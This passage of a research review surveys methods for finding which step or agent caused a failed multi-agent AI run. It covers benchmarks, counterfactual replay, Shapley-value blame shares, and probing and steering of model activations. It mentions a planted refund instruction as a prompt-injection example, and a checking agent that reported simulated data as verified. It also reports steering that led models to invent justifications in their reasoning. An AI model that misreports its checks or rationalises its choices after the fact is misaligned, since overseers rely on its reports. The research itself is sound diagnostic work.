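Causes that predate the run create a similar problem. Suppose nobody had updated the policy database, so the search tool could return only the superseded clause. With an employee who approves everything, the refusal would have been inevitable before the run began, because even a perfect summary gives a score of 0.66. But the formula covers only steps within the run, so it would still select the summary. An engineer who therefore repaired the summarising model would see an identical claim refused again.

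The provision about checkers places the failure at the approval if the insurer's procedure makes the employee responsible for catching errors, even if everyone knows that the employee never reads anything. The auditor then has to choose between what the employee was supposed to do and what they were likely to do. Thompson's point about singling out *the* cause applies here too, because that choice depends partly on what we expect of someone in that job.

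### How well models did in 2025

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems trying to answer questions that required web searches, documents or calculation. In 126 of the runs, software had assembled a team of agents for each question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, which has a fixed set of agents, and can last 130 steps.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they discussed the doubtful cases until all three agreed.

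Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the labelled agent and step in three ways: reading the whole transcript at once, reading one step at a time until it judged that a mistake had occurred, and repeatedly choosing the half of the transcript it judged to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for finding the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Reading one step at a time was best for finding the step, but its average accuracy of 14.2% was barely better than the roughly 12% expected from guessing. On the short runs, reading everything at once was worse than chance at finding the step.

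The results look better if the auditor needs less precision. In the long runs, GPT-4o named a step within five of the labeled one 43% of the time when it read the whole transcript. All three methods also correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made the most decisive errors overall. An insurer could make some use of these results when deciding which component to improve, but a policyholder disputing one refusal could not.

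### Newer models and better procedures

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for newer models. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model found the labelled agent or step.

| Model | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
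| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |

This is a large improvement over GPT-4o, whose best step scores in 2025 were 25.5% on short runs and 8.8% on long ones. The ranking of the new models is much less certain, because the test sets have only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, and a single run separates Opus 5 from the best model in each step column. Opus 5 was correct on 10 of the 28 long runs, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 54%. Some of the improvement over GPT-4o could come from newer models having seen the public Who&When labels in training.

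An older model can do nearly as well with a more elaborate procedure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to map which steps relied on which, trace errors through the map, look for loops in which agents made no progress, and choose among at most four candidate steps. This procedure found the labelled step in 50.0% of the short runs and 32.8% of the long ones. It also includes rules for dividing blame, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out, so part of the gain may come from sharing the labellers' conventions about blame as well as from understanding the runs better.

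Zheng and colleagues also studied seven small open models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to pick out the labelled step as the model processed a transcript. For every model, the probe found the step more often than the model's best written answers did. On short runs, the probes found it 37% to 48% of the time and the written answers 11% to 24%. On long runs, the ranges were 18% to 29% for the probes and 4% to 18% for the answers.

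Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. That seems a little strong, because they trained the probes on the benchmark's own labels, and a probe could learn where labelled steps tend to occur. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), position is the main confound in this kind of task, and researchers should report how much a method improves on guessing from position. Zheng and colleagues compare the probes only with prompting.

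One result is harder to explain this way. The researchers connected the parts of each model that attended most reliably to the labelled step with the parts that produced its answer. This raised every model's accuracy above its accuracy with its best prompt, although the researchers again used labels to choose the parts. The small models probably fail to use some relevant information when they answer, but it doesn't seem likely that they have worked out which step was decisive.

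### What the reader gets to see

A Who&When transcript records each agent's output but not the full instructions and context it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that, without these inputs, developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When. They built TraceElephant, published in April 2026, from 220 failed runs with complete inputs. The runs come from an automatic team-builder, a software engineering agent and Magentic-One.

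To measure what the extra material was worth, they removed parts of it. The reader was GPT-4o, with tools for looking up individual steps.

| Material available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No step inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports a 76% relative improvement in finding the step, which is a gain of 13 percentage points over the 17% baseline. That gain still justifies saving some extra text. In the claim, a reader who had only the outputs would probably never suspect the summarising model.

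Even with complete inputs, early errors were hard to find. In the Magentic-One runs, accuracy was 8% when the labelled step fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may not look wrong until something fails much later.

The transcript can also contain evidence that the agents neglected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 95 failed runs, most of them from Who&When, that Claude annotated. In 68 of these runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A careful reading can therefore help an auditor separate what an agent used from what it had available. But an agent that never mentions a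 document may still have relied on it. Wang and colleagues also have not yet checked Claude's annotations against human ones.

### When experts choose different steps

A model's accuracy is limited by its labels, which are less certain than a single step number suggests. TraceElephant's three annotators first worked independently. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. The annotators then discussed the runs they disagreed on until they were unanimous, as was done for Who&When, so the final labels don't show which runs were disputed.

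Another benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps the disagreement between annotators (In, Kim and colleagues, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, March 2026). Three hired experts independently read 289 runs. They could mark as many steps as they liked, and for each marked step they explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done. Of all the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed at rates of up to about 60%.

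Some of these disagreements were about how to do the task. In one example, two analysts both read the transcript correctly, but one expected the agents to search the web first and so faulted the step where they started writing code, while the other thought starting with code was fine.

The 60% figure shows that experts differ about which steps contributed to a failure, but it probably overstates how often they would differ if they all applied the Who&When definition. The experts were marking every step they thought had led to the failure, and nobody had given them a rule for choosing one. Two experts could therefore mark different numbers of steps and still agree on the worst.

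The re-reading by Wang and colleagues also suggests that the question asked affects which step is named. They asked where the fault that led to the failure first entered the run. In 88 Who&When runs, Claude's answer matched the human label 40 times, was earlier 37 times and was later 11 times. When it was earlier, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. Both answers can be right, since a fault may enter at one step and take effect at another.

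They also found by accident that in 26 of the 58 long runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs. Some of these labels may still be defensible, because an earlier mistake could have ruined the run before the filter stopped the orchestrator. But an annotator who must name an agent has no way to record that the software outside the agents produced the answer.

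### Weak models or a wrong assumption?

Zhang and colleagues took the low scores as evidence that attribution is difficult for models, and much of the later work tries to make models better at it. However, In and colleagues argue that the models were capable all along and that the benchmarks marked reasonable answers wrong because they allowed only one.

Their main evidence comes from a different kind of test, in which they ran each model three times and ranked the steps by how often the model named them. They compared this with a ranking by how many experts had marked each step. The score, which can reach 1, is higher when the steps marked by more experts are near the top. On long runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. On short runs, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31.

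This is good evidence that models notice many of the same problems as experts, but weaker evidence that the earlier scores were an artefact, because the researchers changed the scoring, the labels and the models all at once. They did not test GPT-4o, which produced the 14.2% figure. Newer models also do much better on the original single-answer labels, which suggests that a good part of the 2025 result was due to the model used.

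The strongest evidence for model weakness comes from runs in which people agree on the decisive step. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) collected 400 failed customer-service runs and 86 failed coding runs, each labelled by three people. In one run, a customer wanted to change a flight booking and spend no more than $200. The agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although its instructions said that all flights in a booking must be in the same cabin class. It then made failed payment attempts until it handed over to a human. The agent had forgotten a $30 fee earlier, but the annotators understandably chose the upgrade offer as the decisive step.

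In the customer-service runs, pairs of annotators chose the same step 91% of the time, but the best model with prompting alone found it in only 52.5% of runs. For coding, the figures were 67% and 17%. Disagreement among annotators can't account for gaps this large.

Missing information might explain much of the models' disagreement with the annotators, though. The annotators knew which requirements or software tests had failed, and they also saw suggestions from three models that had the same details. The models in the main test saw only the run and the fact that it had failed. With the extra details, Gemini 3.1 Pro's suggestions matched the final label in 77% of customer-service runs, up from 52.5%, and GPT-5.4's matched in 56% of coding runs, up from 10%. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the annotators had read the suggestions before choosing. The researchers also dropped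 24 coding runs in which no two annotators agreed, so agreement on a fresh set of coding failures would be lower than 67%.

Qi and colleagues also provide some support for the other side. They had three people annotate 50 runs from older benchmarks, including Who&When, and counted only the errors that all three marked. Besides the labelled error, the average run contained about two others that persisted unrepaired to the end. A model that named one of these would get no credit, even though it had found a real mistake.

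Comparisons between methods can be reliable even when the labels are uncertain. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) took 294 runs with several human labels each and repeatedly picked one annotator's answer per run at random. The same method was best at finding the exact step every time. An auditor can therefore put some trust in a benchmark result that shows one method beating another, but an accuracy score such as 36% partly reflects the labels.

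Weak models and missing information seem to explain most of the low scores where an agent broke a written rule, as in the flight booking. The assumption of one right answer matters more where there are separate errors or several reasonable ways to do the task. In the insurance claim, for example, three competent readers could each choose a different step (the summary, the search or the approval), and a better model would not settle which of them was right.

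### Reporting more than one step

Some researchers label more than a single step. *SearchAuditor* (2026) labels a critical step and a range of acceptable steps around it. This helps when readers disagree about where a mistake began, but it wouldn't help with the claim, where a range from the summary to the approval would cover the whole run. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to the failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro avoids after-the-fact judgement by inserting known errors into successful runs.

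A list of contributing steps suits the claim best, but it doesn't show how the errors combine. An engineer who saw the summary, the search and the approval on a list might fix only the summary and expect the next such claim to succeed. It would be more useful to report which sets of corrections would have prevented the refusal, either the summary and the clause together or the approval alone. However, as with a trace, an auditor would have to rerun the scoring model to identify these sets.

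## Testing causes by replaying the run

Counterfactual replay restarts a recorded run from a chosen point with one thing changed, to see whether the outcome changes. Rerunning the claim's scoring model with a corrected summary or clause is a simple case. Who&When defines the decisive step by what would have happened if a step had been correct. Replay can test this, while a person or model reading the transcript can only guess what would have happened.

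For a pipeline that includes language models, the procedure has four steps:

1. Restore the files, databases and conversation to their state just before the chosen step.
2. Change one thing, such as a model's output or a tool's result.
3. Let the rest of the pipeline continue, many times over, because a model may respond differently to the same input.
4. Do the same with nothing changed, and compare how often each version fails.

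If the unchanged run fails in 9 of 10 continuations and the corrected run in 2 of 10, the estimated effect is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

The last step matters because a corrected run may succeed by luck. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) found that rerunning failed web tasks from the start with no guidance repaired 6.90% of them, more than when a model first criticised the failed attempt.

### Causal Agent Replay

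Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a structural causal model. This is a set of variables, each with a rule that produces it from earlier ones, so an investigator can set one variable by force and let the rules determine the rest. Shah writes the run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

where s₀ is the starting state, aₖ is the agent's action at step *k*, oₖ is the tool's result, and y scores the outcome from 0 to 1. An investigator can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or swap in another model from some step onwards. The fifth option, resampling, is the basis of the method. It redraws an action from the same model in the same state, to see whether the outcome depended on what the model happened to do there.

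In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Shah thinks blaming the step that issued the refund would be a mistake, because that step only carried out a decision made in the previous one.

Resampling an early step also resamples everything after it, so an irrelevant first step can appear to matter because the real decision is resampled too. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero, since resampling after that point no longer rescues the run.

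Resampling would not work on the claim's search tool. Given the same search terms and database, the tool would presumably return the superseded clause every time, so the measured effect would be zero. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) calls such a zero "the absence of a measurement". To measure the effect, the auditor would have to replace the clause directly.

Mahale also compared Shah's rule with an alternative that reuses the original run's random draws in every step after the chosen one, which isolates that step's effect. The test used an artificial chain of four steps. Two had no effect on the outcome, one retrieved information, and the last was a tool call that followed the retrieved information nine times out of ten. Shah's rule picked the tool call in all 60 simulated runs, while the alternative picked the retrieval in 52.

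Mahale doesn't consider either answer wrong. Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, while the alternative finds whose action made the difference, so they disagree for much the same reason as TraceElephant and Who&When. In about one run in ten, the alternative returned zero for a retrieval step that clearly mattered, because the step's direct effect exactly cancelled its effect through the tool call.

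Shah validated Causal Agent Replay only on synthetic causal models with a planted answer. In one, it correctly picked the decisive step from three. In another, two steps caused a failure only in combination, and it gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to the theoretical total of 0.91. These tests are a good check on the arithmetic, but they don't show how well the method works on real agents. The demonstrations also used mock tools with no real side effects.

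### Dividing the refusal into shares

The shares of 0.44 and 0.45 are Shapley values, a measure from cooperative game theory. To calculate them for the claim, an auditor would correct the summary, the clause and the employee's approval one at a time. Correcting the approval means the employee reads the file carefully and rejects the refusal. The auditor would credit the first correction that averts the refusal, repeat this for every possible order, and average the results.

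In symbols, let v(T) be 1 if the set of corrections T averts the refusal and 0 if it doesn't. With *n* possible corrections, the share of correction *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out *i*. The refusal is averted if the employee's step is corrected, or if both of the others are. With three corrections there are six orders.

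| Order of corrections | Correction that averts the refusal |
|---|---|
| Summary, clause, employee | Clause |
| Summary, employee, clause | Employee |
| Clause, summary, employee | Summary |
| Clause, employee, summary | Employee |
| Employee, summary, clause | Employee |
| Employee, clause, summary | Employee |

The employee gets 4/6, or 2/3, and the summary and the clause get 1/6 each.

This calculation gives a larger share to the last person able to stop the outcome, because that person can do so alone. The employee gets the credit in every order except the two in which both other corrections come first. If a pipeline makes *m* errors, all of which would need correcting, and one checker could have caught them, the checker's share is *m*/(*m* + 1). With nine errors, it would be 90%. This would be a strange way to assign blame, because the employee's share grows as the insurer's software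 gets worse, even if the employee behaves in exactly the same way.

The shares also depend on which corrections the auditor considers. A refusal threshold of 0.85 would have let this claim through, and if the auditor adds it as a fourth possible correction, the employee's share falls from 2/3 to 5/12. The auditor also reached 2/3 by assuming that a corrected employee reads the file. If the auditor instead resamples the approval from employees' actual behavior, and they approve everything, the employee's share is zero and the two errors get half each.

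Shapley values are a reasonable summary of how much each correction would help. They don't reflect whether the employee had time to read the file or was free to reject the refusal, and both matter a great deal in judging whether the employee deserves blame.

### Which corrections go together

According to *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which deals with losses caused by financial agents, an advantage of Shapley values is that they split the credit evenly when two faults are each sufficient, so nobody has to choose between them. But an engineer needs to know whether both corrections are needed or either one would do, and an even split can hide this because each correction gets half the credit in both cases.

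*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead reports sets of corrections. Its "minimal repair family" contains every set that restores success and includes no smaller set that would also restore it. For the claim, the family would consist of {employee} and {summary, clause}.

The method uses a dependency graph to discard events that couldn't have affected the outcome. It then replays the run with each correction alone, followed by pairs, skipping any pair that includes a correction that works alone. In 90 simulated workflows, it found every repair family with an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for an exhaustive search. It was also correct in all 24 runs of a small language model doing arithmetic. Testing one correction at a time missed every case that needed two.

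The tests were small, and the method had correct versions of the faulty messages to substitute. It also looks only for single corrections and for pairs in which neither event influences the other. More worryingly, when the researchers hid 10% of the links in the graph, the share of families it recovered exactly fell from 100% to 55%. Real provenance graphs could easily be missing that many links.

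### A measure of many hands

In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) try to measure how far a harm came from a combination of agents. They worry about "attribution laundering", in which someone spreads a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that no single agent made a difference. This is a deliberate version of Thompson's case in which each participant's excuse is that someone else would have done it anyway.

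Let v(S) be the fall in the probability of harm when a replay suppresses every agent in the set S, and let A be the set of all agents. The measure is

ρ = [ v(A) − Σ v({a}) ] / v(A)

where the sum adds up the effects of suppressing each agent *a* alone. Suppose two agents each have instructions to leak a document if the other hasn't. Suppressing either one achieves nothing, and suppressing both prevents the leak, so ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If one agent has to find the document and the other has to send it, suppressing either is enough, and ρ = (1 − 2)/1 = −1.

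When ρ is high, investigators can report that the combination did the harm, not just that they found no culprit. ρ doesn't identify who set up the combination, and Sardianos and colleagues warn against reading 1 − ρ as the part of the harm that individuals caused.

The claim shows another limitation. If we use corrections instead of suppressions and consider only the summary and the clause, ρ is 1. Adding the employee, who could have stopped the refusal on their own, lowers ρ to 0, so it no longer shows the joint effect of the two errors. The paper acknowledges that nobody has studied how the measure behaves in such mixed cases. The measure is also untested and uncalibrated, and HANSARD itself is a proposed design, "an architecture, not a system".

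### Replay with real agents

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tested another replay method on actual agents. For each step of a failed run, a model proposed three small corrections. The researchers counted a step as responsible if any correction turned the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) in mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing.

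For web search and medical browsing, however, the researchers had a model predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded instead of re-running it. They checked 30 repairs from each benchmark by hand and estimated precision at 90.9% for search and 86.2% for browsing. The model proposing corrections was also shown the right answer and told not to use it directly. Withholding the answer led to a drop of 21 percentage points on the search benchmark, where the reported repair rate was only 21.9%. A model that knows the answer may be able to insert it at almost any step, so I would put little weight on the search benchmark results as evidence of what caused those failures.

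Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, re-ran every repair. Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer, handling refunds, cancellations and stock. Each of 13 models read 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps, and for each run chose one step and one replacement action. The software rebuilt the state before that step by repeating the earlier actions and checking that every result matched exactly. It then carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. For comparison, it did the same with the agent's original action, which served as a placebo. The score was

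causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. As a placebo, the researchers picked a step at random and replayed the agent's own action, and the run succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, an auditor could have blamed many harmless steps for the failure.

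ReplayRCA gives credit for an effective repair, even if it doesn't address the earliest cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy and correcting the refund both count as good answers. In one actual run, nine models replaced an email at step 43. After each replacement, the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised its successes from none to three.

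Five continuations are enough for a benchmark that averages over 62 failures, but an auditor trying to settle a dispute about a single failure would need many more. With only five, a gap as large as three successes against none would still occur by chance about one time in six if the replacement made no difference.

The models also had information that the employee in the claim lacked, namely that each run had failed. In a second test, models saw the same runs as they unfolded and could replace one irreversible action before seeing how the run ended. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score fell from 45.2 points to 30.6, although three other models showed no clear change. A correction that looks obvious afterwards may therefore have been harder to spot at the time.

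### Planting the error

Another approach is to create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and injected an error there. According to *ReCast*, it kept only the errors that turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks, with 18 types of error.

These labels are much more reliable than an annotator's opinion, because the same run succeeded without the error. But since the design guarantees that removing one error restores success, the benchmark can't include cases like the insurance claim, where either of two errors was enough to cause the failure.

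Planted errors can also be easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that used the reasoning text of only one step at a time. It found the planted error in all 311 runs from one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59% on the same 311 runs when given the whole transcript.

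In the first system, the reasoning text stopped right after the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained models on these labels. The models scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The labels may be correct, but a high score on them doesn't show that a model can find errors nobody planted.

### Restoring the same state

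Replay depends on the restored run matching the original, but the two can diverge even when the snapshot is restored exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots at 24 points in a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random. They confirmed that the restored snapshots were identical to the saved ones, then let a fixed script continue, with no language model involved. The restored run diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

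The cause was the random-number generator. Programs usually take "random" numbers from a long sequence fixed by a starting value, called the seed. The snapshots didn't include the program's position in that sequence, so different tool calls failed in the restored runs than in the live ones. Once the researchers saved the position too, all 24 restored runs matched the live ones at both failure rates.

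Two natural checks would have missed the problem. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 cases because they shared a source, and the final grade never changed because the script retried failed calls. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences would change a language model's behaviour. They want researchers who base claims on replay to publish a "replay certificate", which reports how often an unedited restored run matches the original.

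How often a replay matches also depends on what one compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the documented settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Ignoring the printed output, 66 and 70 runs matched, so most of the differences were in the printed text, chiefly in messages about when login tokens expired.

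An auditor can't always ignore such text, because an agent might react to it. Even a full match can hide a difference. In one case, two reconstructions agreed on all these checks, but when the researchers added a logout at the end, an earlier login token still worked in one and not in the other. This matters for counterfactual replay because a correction takes the run into states the original never reached, where a hidden difference may start to have effects.

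### What the insurer would have to save

To replay the run exactly, the insurer would need each model's full input, version and settings, every tool result, the relevant database contents, and the position of any random-number stream. Sardianos and colleagues call a similar bundle a "determinism capsule".

Saved tool results are particularly valuable because they let an auditor replay a run without repeating actions such as paying a refund. They also preserve errors that somebody has since fixed. If the insurer has updated its policy database, a fresh search would return the current clause, and a replay in which the auditor changed nothing would score 0.68 instead of 0.80. But saved results cover only the requests that the original run made, so if a correction leads an agent to search for something new, there is no saved result to return.

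Exact replay may be impossible if another company hosts the model. Shah notes that hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. The provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the computer rounds its calculations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one hosted model identical requests with the same seed at temperature 1, and none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, and an intermediary may have dropped the seed, but an insurer replaying a run could face the same problem.

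The auditor can still run the hosted model many times and compare rates. This could show that the summarising model omits the date in 30% of attempts, which would help an engineer, but it would not explain why the model omitted the date on this occasion. If the provider has changed or withdrawn the model, the auditor may be unable to measure even the rate. Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no causal claim in that situation.

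Nobody can restore the employee to the moment before the approval, but the insurer could give the same letter and file to other employees with a similar queue and count how many catch the errors. If hardly any did, the auditor would have good reason to doubt that the approval was ever a working check, whatever its Shapley value.

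## Decisions inside a single model step

After using a replay or transcript to narrow the search to one language model call, an auditor can still ask where within that call the decision happened. A model may write several pages of reasoning text before it answers or calls a tool. It also produces activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes each token. An auditor can read the reasoning text directly, though it may omit factors that affected the decision. Activations are part of the computation itself, but interpreting them requires further analysis.

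The insurer in the invented claim wouldn't need to have saved the activations, because an auditor with the model's weights and the complete text of the run could recompute them by feeding the text back through the model. An insurer that uses another company's hosted model usually has no access to the weights, so it would need the provider's help.

### Probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token, often a few thousand numbers long. Researchers train linear probes, like the ones that picked out labelled steps in failed runs, on these lists. For a yes-or-no choice such as whether to call a tool, a probe computes

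ŷ = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *x* is the list of activations at one layer and one token, and *w* is a list with one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. σ then turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of −1.66 gives 0.16. Researchers set the weights using runs whose outcomes they already know.

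A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the choice. The model might not be using that information, so researchers also try steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. They average the activations from runs with a tool call (μ₊), subtract the average from runs without one (μ₋), and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations *h*:

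h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. If behaviour changes, and an equally large push in an unrelated direction has little effect, the tested direction is probably related to the choice.

### Reading a tool choice before the reasoning starts

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two small open models that reason in text before acting. It used two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, where the right response is sometimes to call a tool and sometimes not. The probes read the activations just before the first word of reasoning.

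Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen run with a tool call above a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Before any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. Scores dipped early in the reasoning and were close to 1 by the end. The predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time, but they could still have differed in many individual runs.

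Steering changed many of the choices. The table gives the percentage of 100 test cases that flipped at the strongest setting.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A steering direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

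In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16, and without steering the model correctly explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, its reasoning again noted that the tool only adjusted the volume. It then suggested that the user might want the song played with this tool, concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and made the call. An auditor with only the transcript would see a silly misunderstanding of the request and no sign that somebody had altered the activations.

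Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on the category for 161 of the induced tool calls, and in 156 of those the reasoning either invented support for the call or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering prevented a call, the reasoning justified the change in these ways much less often. It relied mainly on invented facts in only 4 of 88 cases, and was more likely to hedge at length or waver.

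These results are good evidence that the models leaned strongly toward a choice before they wrote anything, but weaker evidence that they had already made the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the steering direction from activations before the reasoning, but they kept applying it while the model wrote, so the steering could have changed the reasoning, which then changed the choice. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with reasoning on than off (62% versus 29% for induced calls on When2Call), which would be odd if the reasoning had no effect on the choice.

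### When a readable answer is not a decision

A probe may predict the final answer without detecting a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a model weighing several candidates writes their names as it goes. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain whatever is needed to produce that name. If that name is also the final answer, a probe could predict the answer just by detecting the next word.

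To separate these possibilities, they trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the candidate the model was about to mention and the other to predict its final answer. The main test used artificial puzzles and applied both probes just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was correct 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The second was correct 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

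Han and colleagues also report a counterexample to their own finding. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and let it reason before answering. This time the probe predicted the final answer much better than the next option the model would mention, beating its baseline by 63 percentage points for the final answer and 23 for the next mention. It predicted the answer well even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe usually predicted that wrong answer, so it was tracking the model's choice and not just the correct answer.

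The researchers can't explain the reversal, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed together. They tried to vary the model and the task separately, but some of the probes didn't train properly. They also couldn't establish what causes the final answer. Their steering method failed its own check, changing none of 400 answers. In a more exploratory test, they swapped in the activations from just before the model mentioned a different candidate. The next mention changed to that candidate 70% of the time, but the final answer changed only 0.5% of the time. The candidate a model is about to mention while reasoning aloud may therefore have little to do with its final answer.

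The warning applies only partly to the tool-choice probes. Just before the reasoning starts, the next word is not a tool call, so the next word alone can't easily explain Esakkiraja and colleagues' early result. It could much more easily explain their near-perfect scores at the end of the reasoning.

### A decision that formed late

In a different kind of task, the choice seems to have formed during the reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided at each point whether to contribute or stay silent. A probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.664 before the reasoning and 0.976 after it. A classifier that saw only the text of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations before the reasoning added little to what could be predicted from the input.

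They also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning first. Its choice was readable at the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, which is unsurprising because its next word is the decision.

There is also reason for caution about the 0.976, because by the end of the reasoning the model has often written down which way it is leaning, and a probe could recover that from the text. Mendi and Bent therefore tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the apparent effect of cutting came from disrupting the format, which pushed the model towards its behaviour without reasoning. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning still pulled decisions back towards the original ones, so the content had a modest but reliable influence.

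### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how much the model needs its reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on four yes-or-no tasks and compared the value of reasoning with how well a probe could predict the answer beforehand. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
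|---|---|---|---|
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

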